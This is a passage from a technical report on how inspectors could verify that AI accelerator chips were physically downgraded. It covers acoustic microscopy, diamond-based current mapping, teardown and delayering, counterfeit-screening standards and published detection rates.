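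To image one layer, the engineer sets a time gate that keeps only the echoes arriving when that layer's echo is due. The transducer moves back and forth over the package, and software plots the strength of the gated echo at each point to make a flat map of that depth, called a C-scan. Shifting the gate produces a map of another layer. At 5,000 points per second, a plausible rate for current machines, scanning a package 6 cm square with points 20 µm apart would take half an hour.

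The heat sink has to come off first, as it does for X-rays. The owner must also agree to let the unit get wet, then dry it thoroughly before switching it on.

### Why a thin gap gives a strong echo

The strength of an echo depends on acoustic impedance, Z, which is a material's density multiplied by the speed of sound in it. When sound passes from material 1 to material 2, the reflected wave's amplitude, as a fraction of the incoming wave's, is:

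R = (Z₂ − Z₁)/(Z₂ + Z₁)

Silicon has an impedance of about 19.3 megarayls, the usual unit, and air about 0.0004. For silicon against air:

R = (0.0004 − 19.3)/(0.0004 + 19.3) ≈ −0.9999

Practically all the sound comes back. The minus sign means that the echo is upside down compared with the original pulse.

Now suppose the silicon is firmly attached to underfill, the resin that surrounds the solder joints. Underfills vary, but a density of 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre and a sound speed of 3,300 metres per second would give an impedance of about 5.9 megarayls:

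R = (5.9 − 19.3)/(5.9 + 19.3) ≈ −0.53

The energy in an echo is proportional to the square of the reflection coefficient, R, so attached resin returns about 28% of the energy and a gap returns nearly 100%. Both echoes are inverted, so only their strength distinguishes them.

*Frequency domain scanning acoustic microscopy for power electronics* (Uhrenfeldt, Munk-Nielsen and Beczkowski, 2018) reports a measured impedance of 24.8 megarayls for a common lead-free solder. Silicon against that solder gives R ≈ +0.12, a faint echo that isn't inverted. In principle, the echo from a broken joint therefore differs from that of a sound one in both strength and sign. Real joints are harder to interpret because they contain several thin layers of metal. *Recent Progress in Structural Integrity Evaluation of Microelectronic Packaging* (Meshki Zadeh, Brand and Dehghan-Niri, 2025) cites an experiment in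 which solder joints gave much stronger echoes than underfill, the opposite of what this calculation predicts. An inspector would do better to compare each joint with the same joint in a reference unit than to rely on the formula.

Acoustic imaging can detect an extremely thin gap. By the standard formula for sound crossing a layer, less than a millionth of the energy would get through 0.1 µm of air at 230 megahertz (MHz). If the same gap replaced solder, the intensity of a 60 keV X-ray beam would change by only about 0.05%. Meshki Zadeh and colleagues report that acoustic microscopes working at about a gigahertz (1,000 MHz) have detected gaps this thin between bonded copper pads. The gap must also be wide enough to detect, and their rule of thumb is that a defect wider than half a wavelength is very likely to show.

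In a direct comparison on power modules, X-rays and ultrasound both revealed voids in the layer under the chip. The X-ray test was quicker, but ultrasound could find faults at the interface that X-rays might miss.

### Sharper images reach less deep

Higher-frequency sound has a shorter wavelength, so it shows finer detail, but it also fades faster in water, resin and silicon. The 300 MHz and 1.12 GHz resolutions below come from a comparison in Meshki Zadeh and colleagues' review, and the 50 MHz figure is an estimate for a typical lens.

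| Frequency | Wavelength in silicon | Resolution across the image | Suitable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MHz | 170 µm | About 60 µm | Layers under resin or several dies |
| 300 MHz | 28 µm | 10–15 µm | Microbumps under a single die |
| 1.12 GHz | 7 µm | About 1 µm | Features close to the surface |

The gigahertz lens in that comparison had a focal length of only 80 µm, so it could not focus on joints beneath a die 700 µm thick. A laboratory would have to grind the die down first, and the accelerator would probably not go back into service.

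The middle row is the most useful for an accelerator. Semmens, in *Acoustic Micro Imaging Analysis Methods for 3D Packages*, shows a 300 MHz image of 20 µm microbumps that join a die to a silicon interposer, an arrangement much like an accelerator's. Separated bumps appear white or are absent from the image. Semmens used 230 MHz for the larger bumps beneath the interposer, because the best transducer for the upper joints usually can't focus that far down. (Semmens worked for Sonoscan, a maker of acoustic microscopes, and the paper gives examples instead of error rates.)

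An acoustic image may show less detail than the transducer's rated frequency suggests, because a pulse contains a range of frequencies and the higher ones fade first. Semmens notes that a 50 MHz pulse may return looking like one from a 30 MHz transducer. A lens that works closer to the package loses less of the high-frequency sound in the water.

### How far down an HBM stack can ultrasound reach?

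Memory stacks are the hardest part of the package to image. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes a test stack built to resemble HBM, with dies thinned to 50 µm. An ultrasound pulse crosses one of these dies and returns in 12 nanoseconds. At 100 MHz, the pulse lasts at least one or two 10-nanosecond cycles, so the echo from the bottom of the die starts to arrive before the one from the top has finished. At 230 MHz the two echoes might just separate, but many HBM dies are thinner than 50 µm, and the higher frequency fades sooner.

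Each boundary also reflects sound on its way back up, sending some of it down again. That sound returns late, at the same time as an echo from a deeper layer. EPP Europe's *sorts out the right echoes* counts at least 17 interfaces in a stack of eight dies, and the repeated echoes add to the direct echoes from those interfaces.

Meanwhile, the useful signal gets weaker. With the impedances above, each boundary between silicon and underfill reflects 28% of the energy. An echo from the eighth layer of joints would cross 28 of these boundaries on its way down and back, leaving only about a ten-thousandth of the original energy. Interference within the thin layers could raise or lower that figure, and absorption would reduce it further. Increasing the amplification helps with deep layers, but Semiconductor Digest's *Stacked semiconductor die inspection debuts from Sonix* (2011) points out that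 it saturates the image of the shallow ones.

Semmens describes acoustic scans of two die stacks. In a bare stack of six dies, 230 MHz scans revealed voids under the first die and another large void further down, although shadows of the upper voids also appeared in the deeper image. The other stack had four dies, each about 80 µm thick, encased in resin. A 100 MHz scan revealed several defects under the deepest die that a 75 MHz scan missed. The clearest image came from processing the signal to keep only its 51 MHz component. Starting with a 50 MHz transducer did not work because too little of its sound returned at 50 MHz.

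Uhrenfeldt and colleagues explain that this kind of processing can help because sound bounces back and forth in a layer above a void, making the layer resonate at a frequency of v/2d, where v is the speed of sound and d is the layer's thickness. On a power module, they used these resonances to remove ghost images of upper voids from a map of a deeper layer. A 50 µm silicon die would resonate at 83 MHz. However, the dies in an HBM stack are mostly the same thickness, so the resonance might reveal a gap without showing which die was above it.

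A second transducer can also be placed underneath to measure the sound that passes through, and a gap at any level casts a shadow. Circuits Assembly describes this as the typical way to image stacked dies, though the shadow does not show the gap's depth. The method would be difficult to use on a mounted accelerator, because the sound would also have to cross the interposer, the substrate, hundreds of solder balls and the board.

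Researchers are trying to improve acoustic imaging of HBM. *Near-Field Synthetic Aperture Focusing Technique to enhance the inspection capability* (2023) combines echoes from neighbouring transducer positions to sharpen out-of-focus layers. Meshki Zadeh and colleagues also mention a neural network that removed noise from acoustic images of GPU packages built with the CoWoS process, but they find that much of the field has not systematically measured how often a method detects a defect. Until someone publishes such figures for HBM, an inspector should probably trust acoustic images of the top few layers and check anything deeper with CT, which can resolve the joints inside a stack.

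### Signs of handling and reheating

A workshop that reconnected a memory stack would probably have to heat the package, clear away old underfill and inject new resin. Each step could leave traces detectable with an acoustic microscope. Trapped air would appear as bright voids, and a poorly bonded edge would appear as a separated layer. The new resin might also have a slightly different acoustic impedance. If it were 5.0 megarayls instead of 5.9, the echo from the silicon above it would be about 11% stronger, which an inspector might notice when comparing the package with a reference unit.

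There is less evidence on reheating. Uhrenfeldt and colleagues repeatedly soldered a power module, which produced excessive voids under both the chip and the layer below it. They were making a test sample, though, and did not measure how many voids a single cycle adds. Power modules also have much larger solder layers than accelerator packages, so their voids are only a rough guide to those in an accelerator.

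None of these signs proves that someone made a particular change, because ordinary manufacture and use produce them too. In *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding*, Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues (2026) describe how a speck of dust or a slightly warped die can trap a void when copper pads are joined directly, and how separation at the edges gets worse as the stack gets taller. Separation can also develop later, through heating and cooling. In *Scanning Acoustic Microscopy Stress Measurements in Electronic Packaging*, Drescher-Krasicka, Moore and colleagues report that separation between resin and die was the main cause of electrical failure during temperature cycling in reliability tests of plastic-encased chips. An accelerator that has heated up and cooled down between jobs for three years could therefore have gaps even if nobody has modified it.

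The agreed downgrade may also have involved heating the package, so an inspector would need an acoustic scan from just after the downgrade for comparison. If a later scan shows a new patch of resin next to a connection the owner was supposed to leave broken, that is much harder to explain than a few voids with no earlier scan to compare them to. Even then, the image is more useful for choosing where to take a sharp CT scan or cut the package open than for proving a violation.

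### Mapping current with a diamond

Electric current creates a magnetic field, which passes through silicon, resin and copper with little disturbance when the current is steady. An engineer can work out where current flows inside a package by measuring the field above it. Quantum diamond microscopy measures this field with a thin diamond plate containing many defects, each a nitrogen atom next to a missing carbon atom. Green laser light makes the defects glow red. Microwaves of a particular frequency dim the glow, and a magnetic field shifts that frequency. A camera records the glow while the microwave frequency changes, which gives the field at every pixel. The engineer repeats the measurement with the current off, subtracts this background, and calculates the current paths from what remains.

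Bisgin and colleagues used the technique on the two iPhone processor packages, one faulty and one working. They first desoldered both packages from their circuit boards and rewired them so that they could power the processor and memory separately. They then examined them in four steps:

| Step | What it located in the faulty package |
|---|---|
| Electrical test | Current rose in a straight line with voltage, a sign of a short circuit somewhere in the package |
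| Thermal imaging with a pulsed voltage | A hotspot at the corner of a small component on the underside |
| Magnetic map | A single current path that led to the hotspot and ended there |
| CT | A chipped corner and a vertical crack between power and ground layers |

The magnetic map also showed the path the current took. At 100 microamperes in both packages, the current split into two branches in the working one, but in the faulty one it all followed one branch to the short. The team already knew where to look, because the thermal image had shown them where to place their 4 mm square diamond. The test also covered only one fault, which was chosen to demonstrate the company's own instrument.

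For an inspector, the more important limitation is that the fault was a short circuit, an unwanted connection, while a severed link is an open circuit. Steady current can't flow through a complete break, so the map would show no current along that path, though it might show current taking another route. Firmware could produce the same result by switching off a transistor. Missing current is therefore weak evidence that someone cut the wire, but current in a supposedly severed path would be strong evidence that the path still works or that someone has repaired it.

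A changing current might locate the break in a cut wire. When the voltage on the wire alternates, a small current flows in and out of the remaining stub as it charges and discharges, and this current falls to zero at the cut. *Sensing Electric Currents in an a-IGZO TFT-Based Circuit* (2025) lists open circuits among the faults that magnetic imaging techniques in general can detect. Bisgin and colleagues expect to find open circuits with alternating or pulsed currents, but they did not test this on the iPhone packages. They also leave HBM stacks and interposers to future work.

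Distance would be a serious problem in an accelerator. A current of 100 microamperes in a long wire produces a field of about 0.03 microtesla at a distance of 0.7 mm, the thickness of a full processor die. That is less than a thousandth of the Earth's field. The image also blurs with distance, and two wires tend to merge if they are much closer to each other than to the diamond. An interposer has wires a few micrometres apart, so a map made through the die could show the current in a broad bundle of wires but probably not in a single wire.

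The method also needs current flowing through the unit, and an accelerator is hard to run under a microscope. The diamond has to sit where the heat sink normally goes, so the processor can't run at full load. Even at partial load, supply currents of many amperes could hide the signal from a single connection. An inspector would more likely leave the processor off and send a small current through a chosen connection. That requires electrical access to the connection and a wiring diagram from the maker, and it may mean removing the package from its board, as Bisgin and colleagues did.

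## What does taking a unit apart reveal, and at what cost?

Ordinary X-ray scanners, acoustic microscopes and magnetic imaging can't show the transistors and finest wiring inside a packaged accelerator. To see those, a laboratory has to take the accelerator apart, which destroys it. Engineers do this regularly to find out why a chip failed or how a competitor built it. Opening a package and cutting through a memory stack is routine work that takes days. Imaging every layer of a leading-edge processor die is closer to a research project and could take months, so an agreement should avoid requiring it where a cross-section would be enough.

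### Opening the package

A technician starts by photographing the board, the package and every label, and recording the serial numbers. If the accelerator still runs, an engineer also reads the identifiers stored in the die's fuses, because they can't be read electronically after the teardown. Close-up photographs may show solder residue, scratches around a connector or a component that looks newer than those around it. Electrical tests come next, then the acoustic and CT scans. These steps leave the unit in one piece, and the scans help the laboratory decide where to cut.

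The heat sink then comes off, unless it was already removed for the scans. If the package has a metal lid, a laboratory can mill it away, according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. An inspector who wants to know whether somebody had already opened the lid has to examine its glue and seal before the milling.

The bare back of the processor die now faces upwards, because chipmakers mount these dies with the circuits facing down. This is the last good chance to photograph the die intact. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* shows that a modified digital camera can therefore photograph the lowest wiring through the back of a chip. The photographs resolve details of about a micrometre, enough to locate memory arrays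 and other large blocks but not individual logic gates. They cost little, and the laboratory can use them as a map in the later steps.

Karadağ and colleagues report that laboratories usually use acid to remove the resin packaging around the dies. The exposed dies may show the maker's name, a part number and a year, which designers often draw in the metal. But the acid destroys any traces of a repair in the resin, so the laboratory should take resin samples first.

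The Canadian firm TechInsights has opened several AI accelerators to find out who made their parts. heise online's *Surprise* reports that the firm bought a Huawei accelerator card, ground down its processor and found TSMC technology inside, although export rules barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei. TechInsights later examined multiple samples of a newer Huawei accelerator, the Ascend 910C, and traced the dies to TSMC and other parts to Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A teardown can evidently identify the kind of silicon in an accelerator. This is much easier than finding a small change to a circuit, because evidence of a die's origin is spread across the die.

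### Cutting through the memory

A laboratory can't cut through a die and then remove its layers evenly, so it has to decide how to divide the unit. A sensible plan is to saw off the memory stacks for cross-sections and keep the processor die whole so that its layers can be removed evenly. But the saw destroys any interposer wiring it crosses. If the agreed downgrade was a cut in the wiring between the processor and a memory stack, the laboratory would want to examine that cut before sawing there.

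To make a cross-section, a technician sets the piece in clear resin, saws close to the place of interest, then grinds and polishes down to it. Under a microscope, the polished face shows the memory stack from the side. An inspector can count the memory dies, follow the TSVs through them and check that each microbump touches its pad. A blank piece of silicon would be obvious because it has no circuits along its surface.

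A cross-section shows only one plane. It exposes a single row of microbumps, and polishing further to reach the next row destroys the first. Polishing can also smear soft solder over a narrow gap or open a new crack. The earlier CT scan helps inspectors choose the plane and check whether a crack was present before cutting.

Cross-sectioning uses a saw, a polishing wheel and a microscope, which most failure-analysis laboratories have. As a rough estimate, one cross-section takes a day or two and costs one or two thousand dollars at a commercial laboratory, so sectioning all the memory stacks in an accelerator might take a week or two.

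### Removing the layers of a die

The metal wiring above a die's transistors has a dozen or more layers, joined by short vertical connections called vias. Delayering removes the layers one at a time so that a microscope can image each one. Laboratories do this with acids, polishing, reactive gases and ion beams, and often need several of these methods for a single die.

Knowing the thickness of each layer in advance helps with delayering. Karadağ and colleagues write that analysts often begin by destroying one sample, cutting straight through the die to measure its layers. Delayering one accelerator properly may therefore use up two, although the measurements would apply to every later unit of the same model.

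Patel, Baur and colleagues (2021) describe in detail how they removed a chip's layers in *A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node*. The term "45 nm" names a manufacturing generation, older than the H100's 5 nm generation. The team, from the research institute Battelle and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, wanted a way to check chips from untrusted factories against their original designs. Their chip had 24 layers. Polishing worked well for the thick upper wiring, but the lowest layers were only 65 to 80 nanometres thick and the team worried about polishing straight through them. For those layers, they turned the chip over, etched away the silicon from the back and finished with an ion beam. This work covered a region of about 0.5 by 0.1 mm, which is 1/16,000 of the area of an 8 cm² processor die.

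Whole-chip delayering is possible on newer chips too. In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) started from the back of the chip. This would suit an accelerator, because the back of its die already faces up. They ground the silicon down to less than 5 micrometres and used an electron microscope to tell apart regions with different doping (traces of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves). They then removed the rest of the silicon with a gas and stripped the wiring with an argon ion beam. Water vapour on the surface helped different materials wear away at similar rates. The surface also gave off ultraviolet light whose wavelength depended on the material, so the operator could tell when the beam had reached metal.

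The gas also etched away the transistors, which were among the first evidence destroyed. An inspector who suspects that the transistors were changed has to check them before the etching or use another unit.

DiBattista and colleagues could pick out individual vias in their images. But some parts of the chip wore away more slowly than the areas around them and kept remnants of the layer above. On one wiring layer, uneven contrast made it difficult or impossible for conventional software to trace the lines. Most of the team works for Varioscale, which develops this kind of equipment, so the published results are probably among the company's better ones.

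A large die is harder to delayer evenly. A Fraunhofer laboratory in Germany delayers chips down to the 7 nm generation, and its presentation *Homogenous Delayering* (2023) calls evenness across several millimetres a challenge at the limits of what is physically and technically possible. The layers are only some tens of nanometres thick, and an accelerator's processor die can be 3 cm across. Keeping the surface level to within 30 nanometres over that distance allows an error of only one part in a million.

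Between removals, the die goes into a scanning electron microscope, which moves a fine beam of electrons across the surface and measures the electrons that come back from each point. Beam electrons that bounce back show metal clearly against insulation, while electrons knocked out of the surface show the fine shape of transistor gates. Douglass's article on ion-beam delayering describes stopping at the chosen metal layer, taking the chip out, imaging it and putting it back for the next removal.

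Once a layer has been removed, the images are the only record of it. Nobody can re-image a blurred patch or check whether a dark spot was a broken wire or a speck of dust. This is one reason Karadağ and colleagues say perfect results require several samples of the same chip.

### Comparing a layout and extracting a circuit

An electron microscope image covers a tiny part of a die, so each layer requires thousands of overlapping images. Software matches the overlaps to stitch the images into a map of the layer, then uses common reference points to align it with the maps of the layers above and below. An analyst can then either compare the maps with what should be there or try to work out the whole circuit.

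In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried the comparison on four chips, from the 90 nm to the 28 nm generation. Rather than manufacture altered chips, one team changed ten logic cells in each chip's design file. Logic cells are standard blocks of a few transistors that designers reuse many times. A second team then had to find where the altered files differed from the real chips.

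The second team ground away the back of each chip, etched off the remaining silicon and imaged only the lowest layer. Its software read the position of every cell from the design file, then rotated, flipped and slightly stretched the coordinates until they matched the stitched images. It then compared the image of each cell with a model image of the same cell type. Designers fill the gaps between working cells with filler, which has no vias, so the software also searched the supposed filler for vias. The team found most of the changes but had the most difficulty with the newest chip. The software needed only two to five hours per chip.

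An inspector could compare the unit with images of a reference unit instead of the design file, so the maker would not have to hand over the design. This comparison would be less reliable, because two dies never polish identically, and differences in brightness or dust would look like differences in the hardware. Imaging only the lowest layer would miss a cut or repair in the wiring above it. It would also miss a change in doping, which *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* warns would be invisible to most forms of inspection, including electron microscopy. A workshop can't readily alter the doping of a finished die, but a factory could change it while making downgraded dies.

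Extracting the circuit takes much more work. Software has to identify every wire, via and transistor on every layer, trace the connections between layers and convert the result into a netlist, a list of the logic gates and their connections. Early mistakes carry through to the netlist, where a missed via becomes a broken connection. Karadağ and colleagues consider manual correction unavoidable in practice.

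*Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes checking that a chip's physical layout matches the layout its maker declared from checking that the declared layout corresponds to the declared design. The second check need not involve extraction, because inspectors could rerun the maker's design software and see whether it produces the same layout. However, that software may use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single design and may not produce the same layout each time.

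If the parties have agreed what a downgraded accelerator should look like, inspectors would mostly need to check that each unit's layout matches. The parties would need to understand the circuit mainly when deciding on the downgrade, to be sure that the proposed change disables what it is supposed to. That analysis might take a year, but they would do it only once for each model.

### Time and cost for a whole die

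Puschner and colleagues spent about 36 hours imaging just under 1 mm² of their 28 nm chip. At that rate, imaging a single layer of an 8 cm² die would take more than three years.

ZEISS makes a much faster microscope that scans with 91 electron beams at once and produces more than three terabytes of image data an hour. The estimates below compare it with an ordinary microscope that spends one microsecond on each pixel. They assume one byte per pixel and leave out overlaps, focusing and handling, so real times would be longer.

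| Pixel size | Data for one layer of an 8 cm² die | One beam | 91 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 8 terabytes | 3 months | 3 hours |
| 4 nm | 50 terabytes | 19 months | 17 hours |
| 1 nm | 800 terabytes | 25 years | 11 days |

Wires 10 nanometres (nm) wide need a pixel size of about 4 nm or finer, by the same two-to-three rule as for X-ray images. If a die has 30 layers and the laboratory images the ten finest at 4 nm and the other 20 at 10 nm, the imaging would take nine days on the 91-beam microscope and about 21 years on the ordinary one. Removing the layers evenly and inspecting the die after each would probably add several weeks, so two or three months in total is a reasonable guess for an experienced laboratory with the 91-beam microscope.

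The time and cost are harder to establish. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) treated both as an open research question, and there still seem to be no firm public figures for a leading-edge die. Karadağ and colleagues mention sample-preparation and imaging equipment costing millions of dollars, and say that practical use is therefore concentrated in national security and supply-chain assurance. According to *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026), delayering and imaging one chip takes so much time and money that any single organisation would struggle to collect images of many.

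Delayering a whole die would cost roughly $750,000 if it took three months of a laboratory's time, assuming the laboratory has $10 million of equipment that lasts five years and employs five specialists at $200,000 a year each. Sharing the equipment between several dies would reduce the cost, and a failed attempt would increase it. Even if this estimate is several times too high, delayering a whole die costs far more than a few cross-sections.

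It is also unclear how many laboratories could do it. Most of the academic work in Karadağ and colleagues' review covers chips from the 180 nm to 28 nm generations. Only four papers cover chips at 22 nm or below, and the reviewers could reproduce the key results of just seven of the 187 papers. Government and commercial laboratories are clearly ahead, as the 10 nm and 7 nm work shows, but they publish little that would let outsiders judge how often they succeed.

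### Delayering random samples in parallel

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* nonetheless proposes that inspectors delayer random samples of AI chips. The main purpose is to find hardware Trojans, malicious circuits that a manufacturer might hide in a chip to defeat its security features. But the paper also suggests delayering chips to check their specifications, by working out from the circuits how many operations or how much data a chip can handle per clock cycle. This comes close to establishing the upper bound on capability that a downgrade agreement needs.

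The paper describes delayering, scanning and circuit verification as technically challenging or ambitious. To avoid long delays, it suggests dividing the work across layers, across sampled chips and within each layer, but says all of this would be expensive.

A laboratory could image all of a chip's layers at the same time by using one copy of the chip per layer and stripping each copy to a different layer. For the 30-layer die above, this would cut imaging from nine days to less than one, but it would require 30 fast microscopes instead of one and destroy 30 accelerators.

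Imaging a different layer on each of 30 units and combining the images could work for a Trojan that the factory built into every chip, since every copy would contain it. The method is a poor fit for downgrades carried out one unit at a time, because the composite would look complete without describing any actual accelerator. Suppose an owner has secretly repaired one accelerator in ten, and the repair shows on only one layer. The laboratory would image that layer on only one of the 30 units, so it would have a 10% chance of finding a repair, the same as if it had fully delayered a single unit. Fully delayering all 30 would give a 96% chance, assuming the analysts recognised every repair they imaged.

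Examining different sampled chips in parallel avoids this problem, as long as each chip is examined fully. Ten laboratories could finish ten accelerators in the time one laboratory takes to finish one, at roughly ten times the equipment cost. According to the paper, removing noise requires multiple samples. Averaging their images makes sense when the chips should be identical, but it could hide one accelerator that differs, so inspectors looking for individually modified units should keep the images separate.

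A laboratory can image each layer faster, without using more accelerators, by using more electron beams. The 91-beam microscope already does this, and the paper notes that some machines for making photolithography masks have 260,000 beams. But those machines only write patterns. An imaging microscope also has to measure the electrons returning from each beam separately, which is much harder with thousands of beams packed together. The paper also suggests slicing the chip perpendicular to its surface, presumably so that several microscopes can share the pieces, but each cut would destroy the wiring in its path. Neither approach makes removing the layers faster.

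For a downgraded accelerator, the most practical suggestion is to scan only a chosen component. If the agreed change is inside a block of 1 mm², an ordinary single-beam microscope could image one layer of that block at 4 nm in about 17 hours. The laboratory would have to keep the surface level over a millimetre instead of 3 cm, and it could image the block in every sampled unit without a 91-beam microscope.

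An owner could leave the agreed block disabled and restore the capability elsewhere. This would be very difficult on a finished die, because a workshop can add a few connections with an ion beam but can't add a new block of transistors. A cooperative factory could build a second copy of the block into a new die, and a scan of the agreed location would miss it. A copy that large might still be visible in infrared photographs of the whole die, if the laboratory took them before grinding.

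## How reliably do these methods find altered parts?

Nobody seems to have published a test of how often inspectors can spot an improperly modified accelerator. The closest evidence comes from electronics buyers, who use X-rays, ultrasound and dissection to screen for counterfeit parts, and from researchers who search chips for hidden circuits. Both groups look for hardware that differs from what the supplier claims, much as an inspector would.

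### Missed violations and false alarms

An inspection can clear a unit that is in violation or flag a compliant one. Sensitivity is the probability that it flags a unit in violation, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a compliant unit.

Suppose an owner has 2,000 downgraded accelerators and has secretly repaired 20 of them. Inspectors examine all 2,000 with a method that has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average, they would get these results:

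| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly repaired | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Properly downgraded | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 117 | 1,883 | 2,000 |

The inspectors catch nearly all the repaired units, but only 18 of their 117 flags (15%) point to a real violation. If the owner had complied fully, the inspectors would still have flagged about 100 units. A flag from this method is therefore a good reason for inspecting the unit again, but it is too weak to treat as proof of a violation.

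A second, slower test can remove most of the false alarms. If its sensitivity were also 90%, its false-alarm rate were 1%, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first test, about 16 repaired units and one compliant unit would fail both tests. But the inspectors would miss about four repaired units instead of two.

### How buyers screen for counterfeits

Azarian (2022), in *SAE AS6171*, lists seven types of counterfeit part. Recycled parts come from scrapped equipment and are sold as new. Remarked parts carry a false label, such as a later date or a different part number. Cloned parts are unauthorised copies. Three other types are a factory's surplus production, defective parts and parts with forged paperwork. Tampered parts are ones that someone has deliberately altered to behave differently from what the buyer expects. An accelerator whose owner has secretly undone a downgrade is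 closest to this last type.

SAE International's AS6171 is a family of standards for testing suspected counterfeits. The current revision of its general requirements is AS6171A, *Test Methods Standard* (2018). Separate documents cover visual inspection, X-ray imaging, acoustic microscopy, electrical tests, opening the package and several kinds of chemical analysis. The most demanding method is design recovery, in which a laboratory works out a chip's layout and function.

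Azarian, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, explains that the tests a laboratory runs on a part depend on a risk score. The score reflects how likely the supplier is to deliver a counterfeit, what would happen if the part failed, and how serious the failure of the whole product would be. It is adjusted for scarce parts and parts with a history of problems. The result places the part in one of five tiers, from very low to critical risk.

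The standard also lists 69 defects that may indicate a counterfeit, such as damaged terminals, faint traces of an old label or missing internal wires. The laboratory picks a set of tests whose average confidence of detecting the relevant defects reaches a target, which is 65% for moderate risk. Azarian's sample set for complex chips at this level includes visual checks, analysis of the metals, a 2D X-ray image, an electrical test and an internal inspection after opening the package. It doesn't include acoustic microscopy, though a laboratory can add it.

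PJLA's *AS6171A Working Document* (2023), a checklist for people who accredit these laboratories, describes the procedure in more detail. If the customer doesn't supply a risk level, the lab must run at least the tests for moderate risk. The lab starts with the tests that are cheapest and easiest relative to their effectiveness, so destructive tests usually come late. It does a general visual check on the whole lot and more detailed tests on a sample.

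The rules for sample size differ between lots of more than 200 parts and smaller lots. In both cases the laboratory allows no failures, so it stops testing when it finds one suspect part. The customer then decides whether to continue with a larger sample or test the entire lot. If 10% of a large lot were counterfeit, a test that never missed a counterfeit would find at least one in a random sample of 22 parts about 90% of the time.

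The 65% target is an average over different defects, not a measured detection rate. A test set can meet it while covering some defects poorly or not at all. Azarian, the committee's chair, writes that the field still needs "unbiased data" on how well the tests work against counterfeits of different quality.

AS6171 is also poorly suited to downgraded accelerators. As of September 2022, it did not cover tampered parts. The committee was planning to add coverage of them and developing a method that checks a recovered circuit for unwanted behaviour, but the 2018 revision of the general requirements is still current. The first edition, SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016), states that the tests may happen to reveal tampering, but that no amount of testing can confirm that a part is authentic. For that, a buyer needs an unbroken chain of custody back to the manufacturer.

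### Undercover purchases of military parts

Between August 2011 and February 2012, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) used a fictitious company to buy military-grade electronic parts online. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes 16 purchases, all from vendors in China. For four of them, GAO ordered part numbers that don't exist, and vendors supplied parts anyway. An independent laboratory tested parts from the other 12 purchases and judged all 12 to be suspect counterfeits.

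The purchases that failed each test, counted from GAO's results, were:

| Test | Purchases tested | Purchases that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 12 | 12 |
| Electron microscopy of the outside | 12 | 10 |
| Opening the package and examining the die | 12 | 9 |
| Analysis of the metals | 12 | 6 |
| Standard solvents | 6 | 4 |
| Stronger solvent | 4 | 3 |
| X-ray imaging | 12 | 3 |
| Package dimensions | 12 | 1 |
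| Solderability | 12 | 1 |

X-ray imaging did poorly because much of the fraud was on the outside, where someone had ground off the original markings and printed new ones. X-ray images can't show this. In the three purchases that failed, the images showed different dies in parts the vendor had sold as identical. In six others, the X-rays showed nothing wrong, but when the laboratory opened the packages, it found die markings that were inconsistent or too sparse to identify the part. As the physics would suggest, X-rays can reveal a die of the wrong size but not a small difference in its markings.

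These counts don't measure each test's sensitivity, because the laboratory used the same tests to decide that the parts were counterfeit. The perfect score for visual inspection is therefore partly circular. GAO did have independent reason to suspect the parts from five purchases, because it had asked for parts dated after the manufacturer stopped making them.

The exercise also gives no false-alarm rate, because GAO didn't mix in any genuine parts. A laboratory that rejected everything would have got the same result. So although the exercise is good evidence that counterfeits were easy to buy at the time, it is only weak evidence of how well the laboratory could tell them from genuine parts.

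### Software that reads X-ray images

An inspection programme that scans hundreds of accelerators would probably want software to read the images. *Computer Vision on X-ray Data in Industrial Production and Security Applications* (Rafiei, Raitoharju and Iosifidis, 2022) surveys such software. Some programs classify a whole image, for example as intact or damaged. Others draw a box around each object of interest or label every pixel. The survey mentions a program that draws boxes to find missing, swapped or wrongly assembled components inside a product. An inspector could use something similar to check for missing memory stacks, and the boxes would show a human reviewer where to look.

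High accuracy in a published experiment may not carry over to an inspection. Rafiei and colleagues note common weaknesses in how researchers set up their tests. Counterfeit detection has another problem, because genuine and fake parts often come from different lots. Software may learn to recognise the lot, or the scanner settings on the day, instead of signs of counterfeiting, and still score 100% on new images of the same parts. A fair test would use fakes from a source absent from the training images.

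There are no known examples of secretly repaired accelerators on which to train inspection software. Inspectors could make some. They could also train the software only on properly downgraded units and have it flag anything unusual, but this would tend to produce more false alarms.

### Forty changes on four chips

Puschner and colleagues' *Red Team vs. Blue Team* gives much better measurements, because the researchers knew exactly what had changed. One team altered ten cells in each of four design files, and another looked for the differences in electron-microscope images of the real chips. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* reports that the second team didn't know what to look for or where.

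| Chip generation | Changes | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 65 nm | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 28 nm | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| All four | 40 | 37 | 3 |

The overall sensitivity was 92.5% (37 of 40 changes), but all three misses were on the newest chip. If the misses had been random, this would have happened only about 1% of the time, so smaller features probably made the search harder. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told the trade fair COMPAMED that image quality gets worse as features shrink, which makes subtle changes harder to detect. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. Becker suggests a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would improve the results.

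Ten changes per chip is also a small sample. A method that finds only 75% of changes would still find all ten about 6% of the time, so the perfect scores on the older chips are less conclusive than they look.

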